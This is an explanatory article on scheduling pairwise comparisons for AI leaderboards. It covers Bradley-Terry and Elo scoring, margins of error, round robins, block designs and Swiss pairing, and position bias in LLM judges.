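# Designing pairwise comparison schedules for reliable rankings of AI systems

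## What a head-to-head ranking measures

A head-to-head ranking orders competitors by the results of contests between pairs of them. Chess players have used such rankings for more than sixty years. Since 2023 they have also become a common way to rank AI systems, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Two models answer the same prompt or play the same game. A person, another model acting as judge, or the rules of the game determine the winner, and a statistical procedure combines many such results into one ranking.

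Pairwise comparison suits tasks that have no answer key. Nobody can mark a cover letter as correct, and two people scoring it out of ten may use the scale differently, but most people can say which of two letters they prefer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say in *Chatbot Arena* that they collect comparisons because a consistent grading rubric is hard to impose on a large crowd.

A model's score in a head-to-head ranking depends on the opponents it met, how often it met them, the prompts and the voters, whereas its score on a fixed exam doesn't depend on which other models took the exam. The schedule is the rule for choosing which two models to compare next, which prompt to use, and when to stop comparing.

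### One battle, from prompt to vote

Arena, a public website that began in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, publishes the best-known ranking of this kind. The announcement by LMSYS, the research group that founded it, ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard had 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

Each vote comes from a battle, which is one comparison of two models on the same prompt or game, ending in a win, a loss or a tie. On Arena, a visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers without names. The site reveals the names after the visitor votes for the answer they prefer. It draws new models after every vote, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). A visitor who cannot decide can continue the conversation with both models or, in the version that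 Chiang and colleagues describe, press "tie" or "both are bad".

Votes cast after the models' names appear do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A response can still reveal which model wrote it by including the name of the model or its maker, so Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove such conversations.

A vote records only that one person, on one prompt, preferred one answer to another. It counts the same whether the preference was slight or overwhelming, and the voter does not have to check whether either answer is true.

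### From votes to a table of win rates

The fullest summary of many battles is the win matrix, a table of the probability that one model beats the other for every pair of models. Filling it in directly takes many votes, because 427 models form 90,951 pairs. If Arena had spread its 9.2 million votes evenly, each pair would have had about 102 battles, enough to estimate a win rate near one half to within about ten percentage points either way.

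The average win rate gives each model a single number, which is easier to read. It is the probability that the model beats an opponent drawn at random from the pool, and is also called the Borda score, after an eighteenth-century voting method. Arena (2026) includes it among the standard charts on its leaderboard. A plain count of wins estimates it well if the opponents were drawn at random. If a model has mostly met weak opponents, the count overestimates its average win rate and needs to be corrected for their strength.

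### The Bradley-Terry model and the Elo scale

The usual correction is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength and derives every win probability from the difference of two strengths. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Write g(A) for the strength of model A, a positive number. Then

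P(A beats B) = g(A) / (g(A) + g(B)).

A model of strength 3 beats a model of strength 1 in three battles out of four. The word "difference" in the definition refers to the logarithms of these numbers. With u(A) = ln g(A), the same formula reads

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(u(B) − u(A))).

Leaderboards mostly print these logarithms on the Elo scale, the chess scale for strengths, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A rating R(A) is a constant plus 400 times the base-10 logarithm of g(A), so that

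P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)).

A lead of 400 points means a 91% chance of winning, a lead of 100 points 64%, and a lead of 10 points 51.4%. The chance of winning depends only on the gap between two models' scores, so adding 500 points to every model would not change any prediction. A score of 1,500 means nothing without the other models' scores.

Fang and colleagues point out that a win matrix for n models has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, while the Bradley-Terry model has only n − 1. For Arena's text board, that is 426 unknowns instead of 90,951. Under the model, a battle between A and B also gives some information about how A would do against C. However, the model assumes that a single set of strengths explains every pairing, so it can't reproduce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A more often than not, as in rock-paper-scissors.

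To find the strengths, statisticians use maximum likelihood: they choose the values under which the recorded results would have been most probable. Let w(i, j) be the number of times model i beat model j. The quantity to maximise is the sum, over all ordered pairs, of

w(i, j) × ln[ g(i) / (g(i) + g(j)) ].

At the best fit, each model's actual number of wins equals the number the formula predicts, given the opponents it met. A computer finds this fit by repeatedly raising the estimated strength of models that won more than predicted and lowering the strength of those that won less. Arena switched to this method in late 2023. It had previously updated ratings after each game, as is done in chess, but changed methods, reasoning that it had the full record of battles and that most models, unlike chess players, do not change from one game to the next.

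The formula does not allow for ties. In 2023, Arena counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Fang and colleagues list alternatives, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, that give a tie its own probability. The choice affects the scale more than the order. On Arena's mid-November 2026 text board, the leading model had 1526 points from 4,273 votes, and an old Meta model released under the Llama 3 licence had 1277. With ties left out, the leader had 1550 points from 3,309 votes and the Meta model had 1194. Nearly a quarter of the leader's battles had been ties, and removing ties widened the gap from 249 points to 356, because half-and-half scoring pulls every win rate towards 50%. The first eight places stayed the same.

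### A worked example

In this invented example, four models, A to D, meet under a uniform schedule, which gives every pair the same number of battles. Each pair plays 80 battles, so each model plays 240. Each row lists a model's wins over the others.

| | over A | over B | over C | over D | Total wins | Average win rate | Fitted strength | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 36 | 69 | 72 | 177 | 73.8% | 9 | 1382 |
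| B | 44 | – | 47 | 70 | 161 | 67.1% | 7 | 1338 |
| C | 11 | 33 | – | 60 | 104 | 43.3% | 3 | 1191 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 20 | – | 38 | 15.8% | 1 | 1000 |

D's strength of 1 and its 1,000 points are arbitrary anchors. The rest follows from the condition on total wins. With strengths of 9, 7, 3 and 1, the formula predicts that A should beat B in 9/16 of their battles, C in 9/12 and D in 9/10. Over 80 battles each, that makes 45 + 60 + 72 = 177 wins, exactly A's total. The other three totals match too. The individual pairings do not all match:

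| Pairing | Observed win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 45.0% | 56.3% |
| A over C | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| A over D | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| B over C | 58.8% | 70.0% |
| B over D | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| C over D | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The fit puts A 44 points ahead of B, even though B won their direct match 44 to 36. Under a uniform schedule, the Bradley-Terry order always matches the order of total wins, and A has more wins because it did far better than B against C. B also has a claim to first place, because it is the only model that beat each of the others more often than not. If C is removed from the pool, B leads with 114 wins in 160 battles to A's 108. Which model is "better" therefore depends on the opponents in the pool and on what "better" means, even before luck is considered.

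Luck does come in, though. Two perfectly equal models would often split 80 battles as unevenly as 44 to 36.

### How slowly precision grows

If two evenly matched models meet in n battles, the observed win rate has a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of 0.5/√n. Near a win rate of one half, a small change in the win rate changes the natural logarithm of the odds by four times as much, so the gap in log-odds has a standard error of 2/√n. One unit of log-odds is 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 Elo points, so the standard error of the Elo gap is about 347/√n. After 1,000 battles, it is about 11 points.

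A 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of battles, so halving the margin takes four times as many battles.

| 95% margin on the gap | Direct battles needed | Win rate of a model ahead by that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 1,200 | 52.9% |
| 10 points | about 4,600 | 51.4% |
| 5 points | about 18,500 | 50.7% |
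| 2 points | about 116,000 | 50.3% |

The situation in the last row occurred in the first week of September 2026, when two Anthropic models led Arena's text board: Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ± 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 ± 4. The margins come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the board by the Chinese technology site IT之家; Arena's own September page lists the scores as 1506 and 1505. If the two errors are roughly independent, the margin on the gap is about √(5² + 4²), or 6.4 points, more than three times the gap. Settling a 2-point difference would have taken about 116,000 direct battles. The two models had 27,189 and 72,099 votes, fewer than that even combined, and those votes came from battles against the whole field.

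The rule for two models also roughly predicts the margins of error on a large leaderboard, since a battle against a well-measured opponent of similar strength carries about the same information. It predicts a margin of 10.4 points for November's leader, which had 4,273 votes, and 4.7 points for the runner-up, which had 20,779. Arena reported margins of 10 and 5.

Uncertainty about a model's score makes its rank uncertain too. Chiang and colleagues rank each model at one plus the number of models whose score intervals lie entirely above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. In mid-November, the top two models each had a spread from 1st to 3rd, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 24th with 3,995 votes and had a spread from 9th to 50th.

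All these margins reflect random variation in which votes were sampled. Chiang and colleagues compute theirs with a "sandwich" estimate of variance, a standard correction that keeps the margins around the fitted strengths valid in large samples even if the true win rates depart from the Bradley-Terry formula. Even with this correction, the fitted strengths can predict the wrong win rate for a particular pair, such as A against B in the example.

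### Why the comparison graph must be connected

A schedule also determines whether a common ranking exists. In the comparison graph, each model is a node, and a link joins each pair that has met, weighted by their number of battles. A uniform schedule links every model to every other. Large leaderboards have missing links, so the estimated relative strength of two models that never met depends on chains of intermediate opponents.

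A chain of battles must connect every pair of models. Suppose A and B have played only each other, and C and D have played only each other. Adding 500 points to both C and D would not change the predicted result of any battle that took place, so the data fit equally well with C far above A or far below it. Fang and colleagues therefore call a connected graph a necessary condition for a global ranking. Connection alone is not quite sufficient. If C and D won every battle against A and B, the likelihood would keep rising as C and D moved up, and the fit would never settle on a finite gap. To prevent this, every group of models must have at least one win or tie against the rest.

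When only a few battles connect two groups of systems, ratings can't be compared reliably across the groups. Suppose A meets B 1,000 times, C meets D 1,000 times, and B meets C ten times. Squared standard errors add along the chain, so the gap between A and D has a standard error of about 111 points, nearly all of it from the ten battles between B and C. Another 10,000 battles within either pair would barely reduce it.

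Arena ran into a version of this problem in 2023, when it began to rate two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 separately. The March release scored 1201 and the June release 1152. The March release had left the site in late June, so it had never been compared with models added later. Arena said the gap might be due to these missing comparisons, a change in the site's users, or a real preference for the older release. It then put the March release back online to compare it with newer models, including its own successor. After 1,000 new votes the older model was still doing well, which suggests that the missing comparisons don't fully explain the gap.

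### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a ranking reliable may mean that a new sample of battles, collected the same way, would produce the same order. Margins of error and rank spreads estimate this repeatability, and more votes improve it.

They may instead mean that the ranking is close to a target ranking, the order that unlimited data would give under a stated set of opponents, prompts and voters. More votes help here only if they come from that set. Of the conversations that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024, 77% were in English and fewer than 2% in Spanish. Ten times as many votes in those proportions would have given a company choosing a model for Spanish-speaking customers narrower margins of error, but on a ranking that still reflected mostly English prompts. The target needs to be stated even when the data are perfect, as the example of models A and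 B showed.

The third meaning of reliability is resistance to manipulation. A voter may recognise a favourite model by its style and vote for it, and a developer may enter many versions and publish only the luckiest score. Chiang and colleagues took a first step against suspicious voting by testing whether a new visitor's votes fit the record of earlier votes on the same pairs. A narrow margin of error does not protect against manipulation, because the usual calculation treats every vote as honest.

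Researchers disagree about which design serves these aims best, and five approaches have serious support. The simplest is to compare every pair equally often, so that no model's score depends on a favourable draw of opponents. A second, taken from chess and other tournaments, is to pair models of similar strength, since a predictable result adds little information. Statisticians who work on active ranking would use the remaining uncertainty to choose each new pair and would stop once the order is clear enough. Others would drop ratings and treat the task as sorting, which only requires working out which models rank above which others. A fifth group draws on elections and game theory, treating results as votes to combine or as payoffs in a game, and looks for an order that makes sense even when the results contain cycles.

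## The case for comparing every pair equally often

Under a uniform schedule, every model faces the same opponents the same number of times. Supporters argue that this makes scores easy to interpret. If ten models have each met the other nine 40 times, a model's share of wins is its average win rate against a published list of opponents, and nobody has to correct for some models facing weaker opponents. The target ranking is also easy to define, as the order of those win rates if play went on forever. Using Bradley-Terry strengths instead would change the gaps between models but not their order.

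The organisers also fix the schedule before the first battle. No person or algorithm chooses the pairings after that, so no model can get weaker opponents or more exposure because someone expects it to do well.

Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where language models play games against each other, compares every pair equally often. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a competition among ten leading models in which each pair played 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of poker. The platform also runs knockout brackets for the public, but the team bases its analysis on the full set of pairings. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, use every pairing of nine joke-writing models for their main leaderboard and keep a schedule with fewer comparisons as an alternative. PlannerArena, the human evaluation in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*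 (2025), spread 3,500 battles evenly because it had only six models.

### Round robins and the circle method

In a round robin, every entrant meets every other entrant, so M entrants produce M(M − 1)/2 pairings. The circle method sorts these pairings into rounds in which each entrant plays once. With six entrants, the numbers 1 2 3 go in a top row and 6 5 4 in a row below, and each number is paired with the one underneath. For the next round, 1 stays in place and the other five move one position clockwise.

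| Round | Top row | Bottom row | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 | 6 5 4 | 1–6, 2–5, 3–4 |
| 2 | 1 6 2 | 5 4 3 | 1–5, 6–4, 2–3 |
| 3 | 1 5 6 | 4 3 2 | 1–4, 5–3, 6–2 |
| 4 | 1 4 5 | 3 2 6 | 1–3, 4–2, 5–6 |
| 5 | 1 3 4 | 2 6 5 | 1–2, 3–6, 4–5 |

After five rounds, each of the 15 pairs has met exactly once. With an odd number of entrants, the organisers add a dummy, and the entrant paired with it sits out that round.

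If the money runs out after any complete round, every model has played the same number of battles. Repeating the whole cycle also spreads each pair's battles over the full test period, which helps if a developer updates a model partway through. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) ran 20 language models through five board games this way. Each cycle took 190 matches per game, and three cycles, each in a new random order, brought the total across all five games to 2,850.

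### Blocks and random draws

Sometimes a single prompt or judge cannot cover all the models. Agricultural researchers use balanced incomplete designs for a similar problem, when a field is too small for every variety of wheat. Bailey and Cameron (2011), in *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, define such a design as a set of equal-sized blocks, each containing only some of the treatments, in which every pair of treatments appears together in a block equally often.

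Seven models, numbered 1 to 7, can be grouped into seven blocks of three: 124, 235, 346, 457, 156, 267 and 137. Each block gets its own prompt, its three models answer it, and a judge compares their answers. The judge compares every pair of models exactly once, and the models write 21 answers instead of the 49 needed if all seven answered every prompt.

Bailey and Cameron report that balanced designs, where they exist, give the best precision on all the usual criteria for a given number and size of blocks. They don't exist for every number of models, number of blocks and block size. If each of M models appears in r of b blocks of size k, and each pair shares λ blocks, then M × r must equal b × k, and r(k − 1) must equal λ(M − 1). With an eighth model and blocks of three, the smallest whole-number solution has 56 blocks. A balanced design must also still compare every pair, so with two models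 to a block it is just a round robin. *JointRank* (2025), a method for ranking large sets from small blocks, therefore recommends a looser design when judging is expensive, in which every item appears equally often and the comparison graph is connected, but some pairs never appear together.

Drawing pairs at random is simpler still, and suits a website whose number of visitors isn't known in advance. Every pair is equally likely to be next, although the actual counts will differ somewhat. Fang and colleagues note that much of the modern theory of the Bradley-Terry model assumes such random pairing, because full round robins require too many comparisons for large pools.

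A random draw doesn't need to cover every pair. With M models, the comparison graph becomes connected once each pair's chance of meeting reaches about ln(M)/M. For 427 models, the size of Arena's text board, that is 1.4%, or about 1,300 pairs. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) proves that all the strengths can be estimated accurately if the chance exceeds this level by another logarithmic factor. For 427 models, that suggests about 9% of pairs, though this figure is only a guide because the theorem concerns growth rates. The theorem sets a minimum chance for each pair but no maximum, so some pairs may meet far more often than others.

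### How the layout sets precision

The variance of an estimated gap (the square of its standard error) depends on which pairs have met and how often. For two evenly matched models that have met n times, the standard error of 2/√n means a variance of 4/n in the log-strength gap. If one model wins with probability p, the general formula is

1 / (n p(1 − p)).

For longer chains and loops, statisticians borrow the rules for electrical circuits. They treat each link in the comparison graph as a resistor whose resistance is the variance above. Resistances add along a chain, and their reciprocals add across parallel routes. Han and colleagues show that in large, well-connected graphs, the variance of the estimated gap between two models is the effective resistance between them, meaning the resistance of the single resistor that could replace the whole network.

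Suppose A has met B 100 times and B has met C 100 times, with all three models equally strong. Each link has a resistance of 1/(100 × 0.25) = 0.04. A and C are connected only through B, so the variance of their gap is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, a standard error of about 49 Elo points. Now let A and C play 100 battles of their own. The direct route has a resistance of 0.04 and the route through B still has 0.08, so the variance falls to

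1 / (1/0.04 + 1/0.08) = 0.027,

a standard error of about 28 points.

The round robin is also better when it uses 200 battles, like the other schedule, instead of 300. Spreading the 200 battles evenly over the three pairs gives each link a resistance of 0.06 and each gap a variance of 0.04. The A–C variance is half what it was under the other schedule, and the other two gaps are just as precise.

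The same rules give the standard errors for larger pools. In this table, ten equally strong models play 1,800 battles in total, which matches Game Arena's rate of 40 chess games per pair.

| Layout | Pairs that meet | Battles per pair | Standard error, best-measured gap | Standard error, worst-measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 45 | 40 | 25 points | 25 points |
| Two groups of five; each model meets only the other group | 25 | 72 | 25 | 26 |
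| All nine others meet one baseline model | 9 | 200 | 25 | 35 |
| Two full round robins of five, joined by one pair | 21 | about 86 | 24 | 50 |
| A single chain | 9 | 200 | 25 | 74 |

Even the best of these layouts gives fairly imprecise ratings. A standard error of 25 points means a 95% margin of error of about 48 points, while the top two models in Game Arena's main chess contest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, were 28 points apart.

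Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out which layouts are best for a fixed number of battles. With M models and N battles, the total squared error of the estimated strengths is at least of order M²/N under any layout. The full round robin, the two-group layout and the single baseline all achieve this rate, as do "expanders", sparse graphs in which each model meets only a few others but no bottleneck divides the pool. For a chain, a ring, or two clusters joined by one link, the error is at least of order M³/N, so these layouts fall further behind as the pool grows. The team also tested five layouts on paid online workers, who judged the areas of circles, people's ages and the distances between cities. The full round robin did best and the chain did worst.

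These rates ignore constant factors, which can matter in practice. *Optimal Resistor Networks* (Johnson and Walters, 2022) shows that equal weight on every pair gives the lowest possible average resistance for a fixed total conductance (the reciprocal of resistance). Comparing every system only with a shared baseline gives nearly twice that average in a large pool. Bailey and Cameron remark that scientists tend to like baseline designs because they have been taught to compare every treatment with a control.

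A sparse layout can be nearly as precise as the full round robin. By Johnson and Walters's rule of thumb, if each model in a large pool meets ten opponents chosen at random, the average variance is only about 12% higher than if the same number of battles covered every pair. Shah and colleagues themselves recommend a sparse expander when the budget is small. Precision under the Bradley-Terry model is therefore a good reason to spread battles widely and evenly, but a weak reason to compare every pair.

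### Balancing position and luck

Models that meet the same opponents can still be ranked unfairly if one side starts with an advantage. In chess, White has the advantage of moving first. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) estimates White's average score at 53.4%, 53.0% and 51.8% when the chess program Stockfish plays itself at three increasing levels of strength. A score of 53% corresponds to a lead of about 21 Elo points, so a model that always played White would gain that lead without being any stronger. In Game Arena, each model plays each opponent 40 times, 20 as White and 20 as Black. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) also has each model play both roles, and most models' win rates in the two roles differ by less than five percentage points.

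When a language model acts as judge, the order of the answers can matter much more. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian, then showed pairs of summaries of similar length to four judge models in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the winner on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and on 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The judges usually favoured the position next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom could reverse the bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) also finds large differences between judges, from almost no bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash to a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5.

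A fixed correction for the first-answer advantage would therefore be unreliable. Showing every pair in both orders is safer. If a judge picks the first answer both times, each model gets one win, so the bias favours neither. But the two judgements still cost money and give no information about which answer is better. These split results also pull win rates towards 50%. Zarei and colleagues reduced the waste by letting judges answer "equal" and asking them to assess the summaries criterion by criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. That makes the judges more consistent, though not necessarily closer to what human readers prefer.

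If a judge scores a whole series of answers, each score may depend on the answer before it. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, show that shuffling the series and averaging the scores still ranks the models correctly, provided the models are not too close. When they are close, a Williams square can give more precision from the same number of judgements. Each answer in the square appears once in every position and directly follows every other answer equally often. For four answers, the orders 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132 form such a square.

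Schedules for games with cards or dice need to balance luck as well as position. Game Arena deals each sequence of 100 poker hands twice, swapping the players' seats and cards the second time, so that both models get the same good and bad hands. Some luck remains because the players' choices make the two sessions play out differently. Mahjong has four seats, so *Text Is the Bottleneck* (2026) plays each of 25 random seeds (the numbers that fix the deal) four times, with the model under test in a different seat each time.

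### The cost, and what it buys

The main objection is that comparing every pair equally often takes too many battles. Ten models form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. For the 427 models on Arena's text board, a round robin at 40 battles per pair would take 3.6 million battles, and the next model to join would need another 17,080. Many of those battles would reveal little because they would pit a strong model against a weak one, with little doubt about the winner. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed number of games per pair is inefficient, though simple and reproducible, and they want a future scheduler to give more games to pairs whose order is still unclear. They limited the competition to ten models so that they could run enough games for each pair.

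A round robin also requires every model to be available, but developers withdraw old models as they release new ones. A leaderboard that runs for years will therefore have some pairs that were never compared, however carefully its organisers plan.

Supporters argue that the extra comparisons can answer questions that come up later. An adaptive schedule designed to find the best model will leave little data on mid-ranked models, which may be the ones a buyer on a tight budget is considering. With an even design, the buyer can compare any subset of models using their results against each other. Other readers can look for cycles, check whether one model beats all the rest, or remove a model they consider irrelevant and recalculate. In Game Arena's poker contest, Grok 4 came third by chips won per hand. The full table of pairings shows that it had a winning record against only three of its nine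 opponents, and that its total came from a few very large wins, including one over GPT-5 mini, against which it won 90% of its matches. Someone who cares more about consistency than about margins can re-rank the models from the same data.

This reply is stronger when people doubt the Bradley-Terry formula. If the formula holds, enough battles on a connected graph can predict the result between two models that have never met. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) examines the weaker assumption that the models have a true order and that a better model does at least as well as a worse one against any third. Under that assumption alone, many sparse but connected layouts leave errors in the win matrix that more data on the same pairs cannot remove, so in the worst case, the only way to learn how two models do against each other is to compare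 them directly.

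## The case for pairing models of similar strength

Many battles in a round robin have an obvious winner. Organisers of large chess tournaments avoid this by pairing players of similar strength, and some AI leaderboards now do the same. Supporters argue that close pairing produces a more precise ranking from the same number of battles.

### How much a single battle reveals

The variance of an estimated gap between two models is 1/(n p(1 − p)), where n is the number of battles and p is the chance that one of the two models wins. Each battle therefore adds p(1 − p) to the precision, which is the reciprocal of the variance. This contribution, called Fisher information, is largest when p is one half.

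| Elo gap | Stronger model's win rate | p(1 − p) | Battles that equal 100 even ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.230 | 109 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 137 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 303 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.010 | 2,550 |

A battle between equally rated models provides about three times as much information about their rating gap as a battle between models 400 Elo points apart. At a 400-point gap, the favourite wins about nine times out of ten, so most results are expected and add little information. It takes many battles to tell a 91% win rate from a 93% one, even though the rating gaps they imply differ by almost 50 Elo points.

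Wang, He and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Inclusion Arena* to design a leaderboard that collects votes inside consumer apps. They also express it in terms of entropy, which measures how unpredictable a result is. A battle between equally rated models has 1 bit of entropy, while one with a 400-point rating gap has 0.44 bits.

The benefit of pairing similar models depends on how much the models being ranked differ in strength. On Arena's mid-November text board, with ties left out, the leader was 356 points ahead of the old Llama 3 model, so a battle between them carries about 40% as much information as one between equally strong models. When two models are within 100 points of each other, less than 8% of the information is lost.

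The table also covers only the gap between the two models that meet. If models A and C are 400 points apart and play 300 battles, the standard error of their measured gap is about 35 points. If the organisers instead split those battles equally between A–B and B–C, where B is midway between A and C, the standard error rises to 47 points because the errors from both links combine. With an 800-point gap, C almost never beats A, so comparing them through B is better, with a standard error of 70 points rather than 101. Close pairing is therefore best for ordering neighbouring models, but a chain of very small gaps is a poor way to measure a large one.

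### The Elo update

To pair similar models, organisers need an estimate of each model's strength while the contest is still running. The chess method, named after Arpad Elo, updates two ratings after each game. If A has rating R and the formula gives it an expected score of E, its new rating is

R′ = R + K(S − E),

where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The constant K sets the size of the step.

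An upset changes the ratings more than an expected result does. If A has 1,600 points, B has 1,500 and K is 32, A's expected score is 0.64. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points and B loses the same number. If A is beaten, it loses 20.5 points, and if the two draw, it loses 4.5.

A large K lets a rating follow a player who is improving quickly, but also makes the rating jump around more. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual chess values as 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players. At K = 32, a battle against an equal, correctly rated opponent closes on average just under 5% of the gap between a model's current and true ratings, so the influence of an old result halves in about 15 battles, compared with about 480 at K = 1.

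### What Glicko and TrueSkill add

An Elo rating of 1,500 looks the same after three games as after three hundred. Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman developed in the 1990s, adds a rating deviation, a standard error for each player's rating. The deviation shrinks as the player competes and grows during inactivity. After t rating periods without a game, an initial deviation RD becomes

√(RD² + c²t),

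up to a ceiling, usually 350 points. The constant c reflects how quickly players' abilities change.

With c² = 1,200, a deviation of 50 points grows to about 180 after 25 idle periods. If the player then beats an opponent with the same rating and a deviation of 50, their rating rises by 73 points, compared with 7 without the break. In effect, Glicko gives each player a separate K, which is large when little is known about them.

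TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers published in 2006 for online games, represents the belief about each player's skill as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each result shifts the players' curves and usually narrows them. The method also handles teams and games with more than two sides. To choose opponents, it computes a match-quality score,

√(2β²/V) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2V)), with V = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²,

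where β measures how much a player's performance varies from game to game. The score is highest for two players who are known to be equal. With TrueSkill's standard starting values, two newcomers score only 45%, although their means are identical, because they could turn out to be very different. For two equal players with σ = 1, the score is 97%.

This score is designed to give players an even game, but a leaderboard's organisers want reliable rankings. A newcomer's battles usually change the ratings most, so organisers would do better to give more battles to models whose ratings are uncertain, as sampling by confidence interval does.

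### Fixed models and models that change

Chess players improve, age and get out of practice, so their old games gradually lose relevance. A language model with fixed weights doesn't change, so its rating deviation shouldn't grow while it is idle, and a battle from last year should count as much as one from yesterday if the prompts and voters are comparable. For such models, the useful part of Glicko and TrueSkill is that they measure uncertainty separately for each competitor.

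Companies can change hosted models without notice, which breaks the assumption that a model's strength stays constant. Arena therefore tries to request a specific version of each model. It rated the releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo separately, as it did with GPT-4. The two earliest scored almost the same (1106 and 1112), while a third did noticeably worse over more than 5,000 votes.

If a company doesn't disclose its model versions, organisers can let the uncertainty in a model's rating grow with time, as Glicko does, or use one of the extensions described by Fang and colleagues that treat strength as a function of time. Organisers can't tell from the votes alone, with either method, whether the model changed or its users did. New battles against a few models with fixed weights would help, because a change in users should affect those models' results too.

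### The Swiss system on eight entrants

Chess tournaments often have too many players for a round robin. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (Csató and Sziklai, 2026) traces the usual solution, the Swiss system, to a Swiss teacher, Julius Müller, and dates its first use to 1895. Everyone plays a fixed number of rounds, nobody is eliminated, and in each round players face opponents with similar scores whom they haven't yet played. Players have no scores before the first round, so organisers pair them using an outside ranking, according to the review *Tournament design* (2024).

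Suppose there are eight models, numbered from 1 (the strongest) to 8, the stronger model always wins, and the outside ranking is correct. Under the Dutch pairing rule used in chess, the top half of each score group plays the bottom half.

- Round 1 pairs 1–5, 2–6, 3–7 and 4–8. Entrants 1 to 4 win.
- Round 2 pairs the winners as 1–3 and 2–4, and the losers as 5–7 and 6–8. Entrants 1 and 2 now have two wins, 3 to 6 have one, and 7 and 8 have none.
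- Round 3 pairs 1–2, 3–5, 4–6 and 7–8.

Entrant 1 finishes with three wins, entrants 2, 3 and 4 with two, entrants 5, 6 and 7 with one, and entrant 8 with none. A common tie-break, the Buchholz score, adds up the wins of each entrant's opponents. Here it puts everyone in the right order, after 12 matches instead of the round robin's 28.

This success depends on a good draw. The Monrad rule pairs neighbours inside each score group, which sounds closer to the idea of matching equals. With the same eight entrants, it produces this tournament:

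| | Dutch rule | Monrad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1–5, 2–6, 3–7, 4–8 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| Round 2 | 1–3, 2–4, 5–7, 6–8 | 1–3, 5–7, 2–4, 6–8 |
| Round 3 | 1–2, 3–5, 4–6, 7–8 | 1–5, 2–3, 6–7, 4–8 |
| Three wins | 1 | 1 |
| Two wins | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 5, 6 |
| One win | 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 7 |
| No wins | 8 | 8 |
| Order after tie-break | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4, 8 |

Under the Monrad rule, entrant 4 finishes seventh because it met 3 and 2 in its first two rounds. Entrant 5 finishes second after meeting 6 and 7. First and last place are still correct, as they always are without upsets, because only the best entrant can win all three matches and only the worst can lose all three. Earlier work cited by Csató and Sziklai also found that with eight players, three rounds and no upsets, the Swiss system gets the ends of the ranking right but not the middle.

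### What tournament research found

In *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments*, Führlich, Cseh and Lenzner (2021) compared five pairing rules in simulations with upsets and imperfect outside ratings. The Burstein rule, which pairs the highest-ranked player in a score group with the lowest, gave the most accurate rankings. The Monrad rule gave the least accurate, worse than even random pairing within score groups. They attribute the better rankings mainly to larger differences in strength between opponents.

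This result seems to contradict the p(1 − p) argument because Swiss tournaments are short and rank players mainly by their number of wins. If two strong players meet early, at least one of them must drop points, and the ranking makes little allowance for the strength of the opponent. Führlich and colleagues also cite a method by Glickman and Jensen that pairs players to gain the most information about their skill. It did better than Swiss and random pairing in tournaments of at least 16 rounds, but most chess events have fewer than ten. AI leaderboards can run far more rounds and can correct for opponents' strength with the Bradley-Terry model, so the Swiss result is less of a problem for them.

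Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021) compared whole tournament formats for 32 players in *The efficacy of tournament designs*. They simulated a million tournaments for each of six sets of win probabilities, three of them derived from real ratings in chess, football and tennis. They measured accuracy by counting inversions, which are pairs of players in which the weaker one finished higher.

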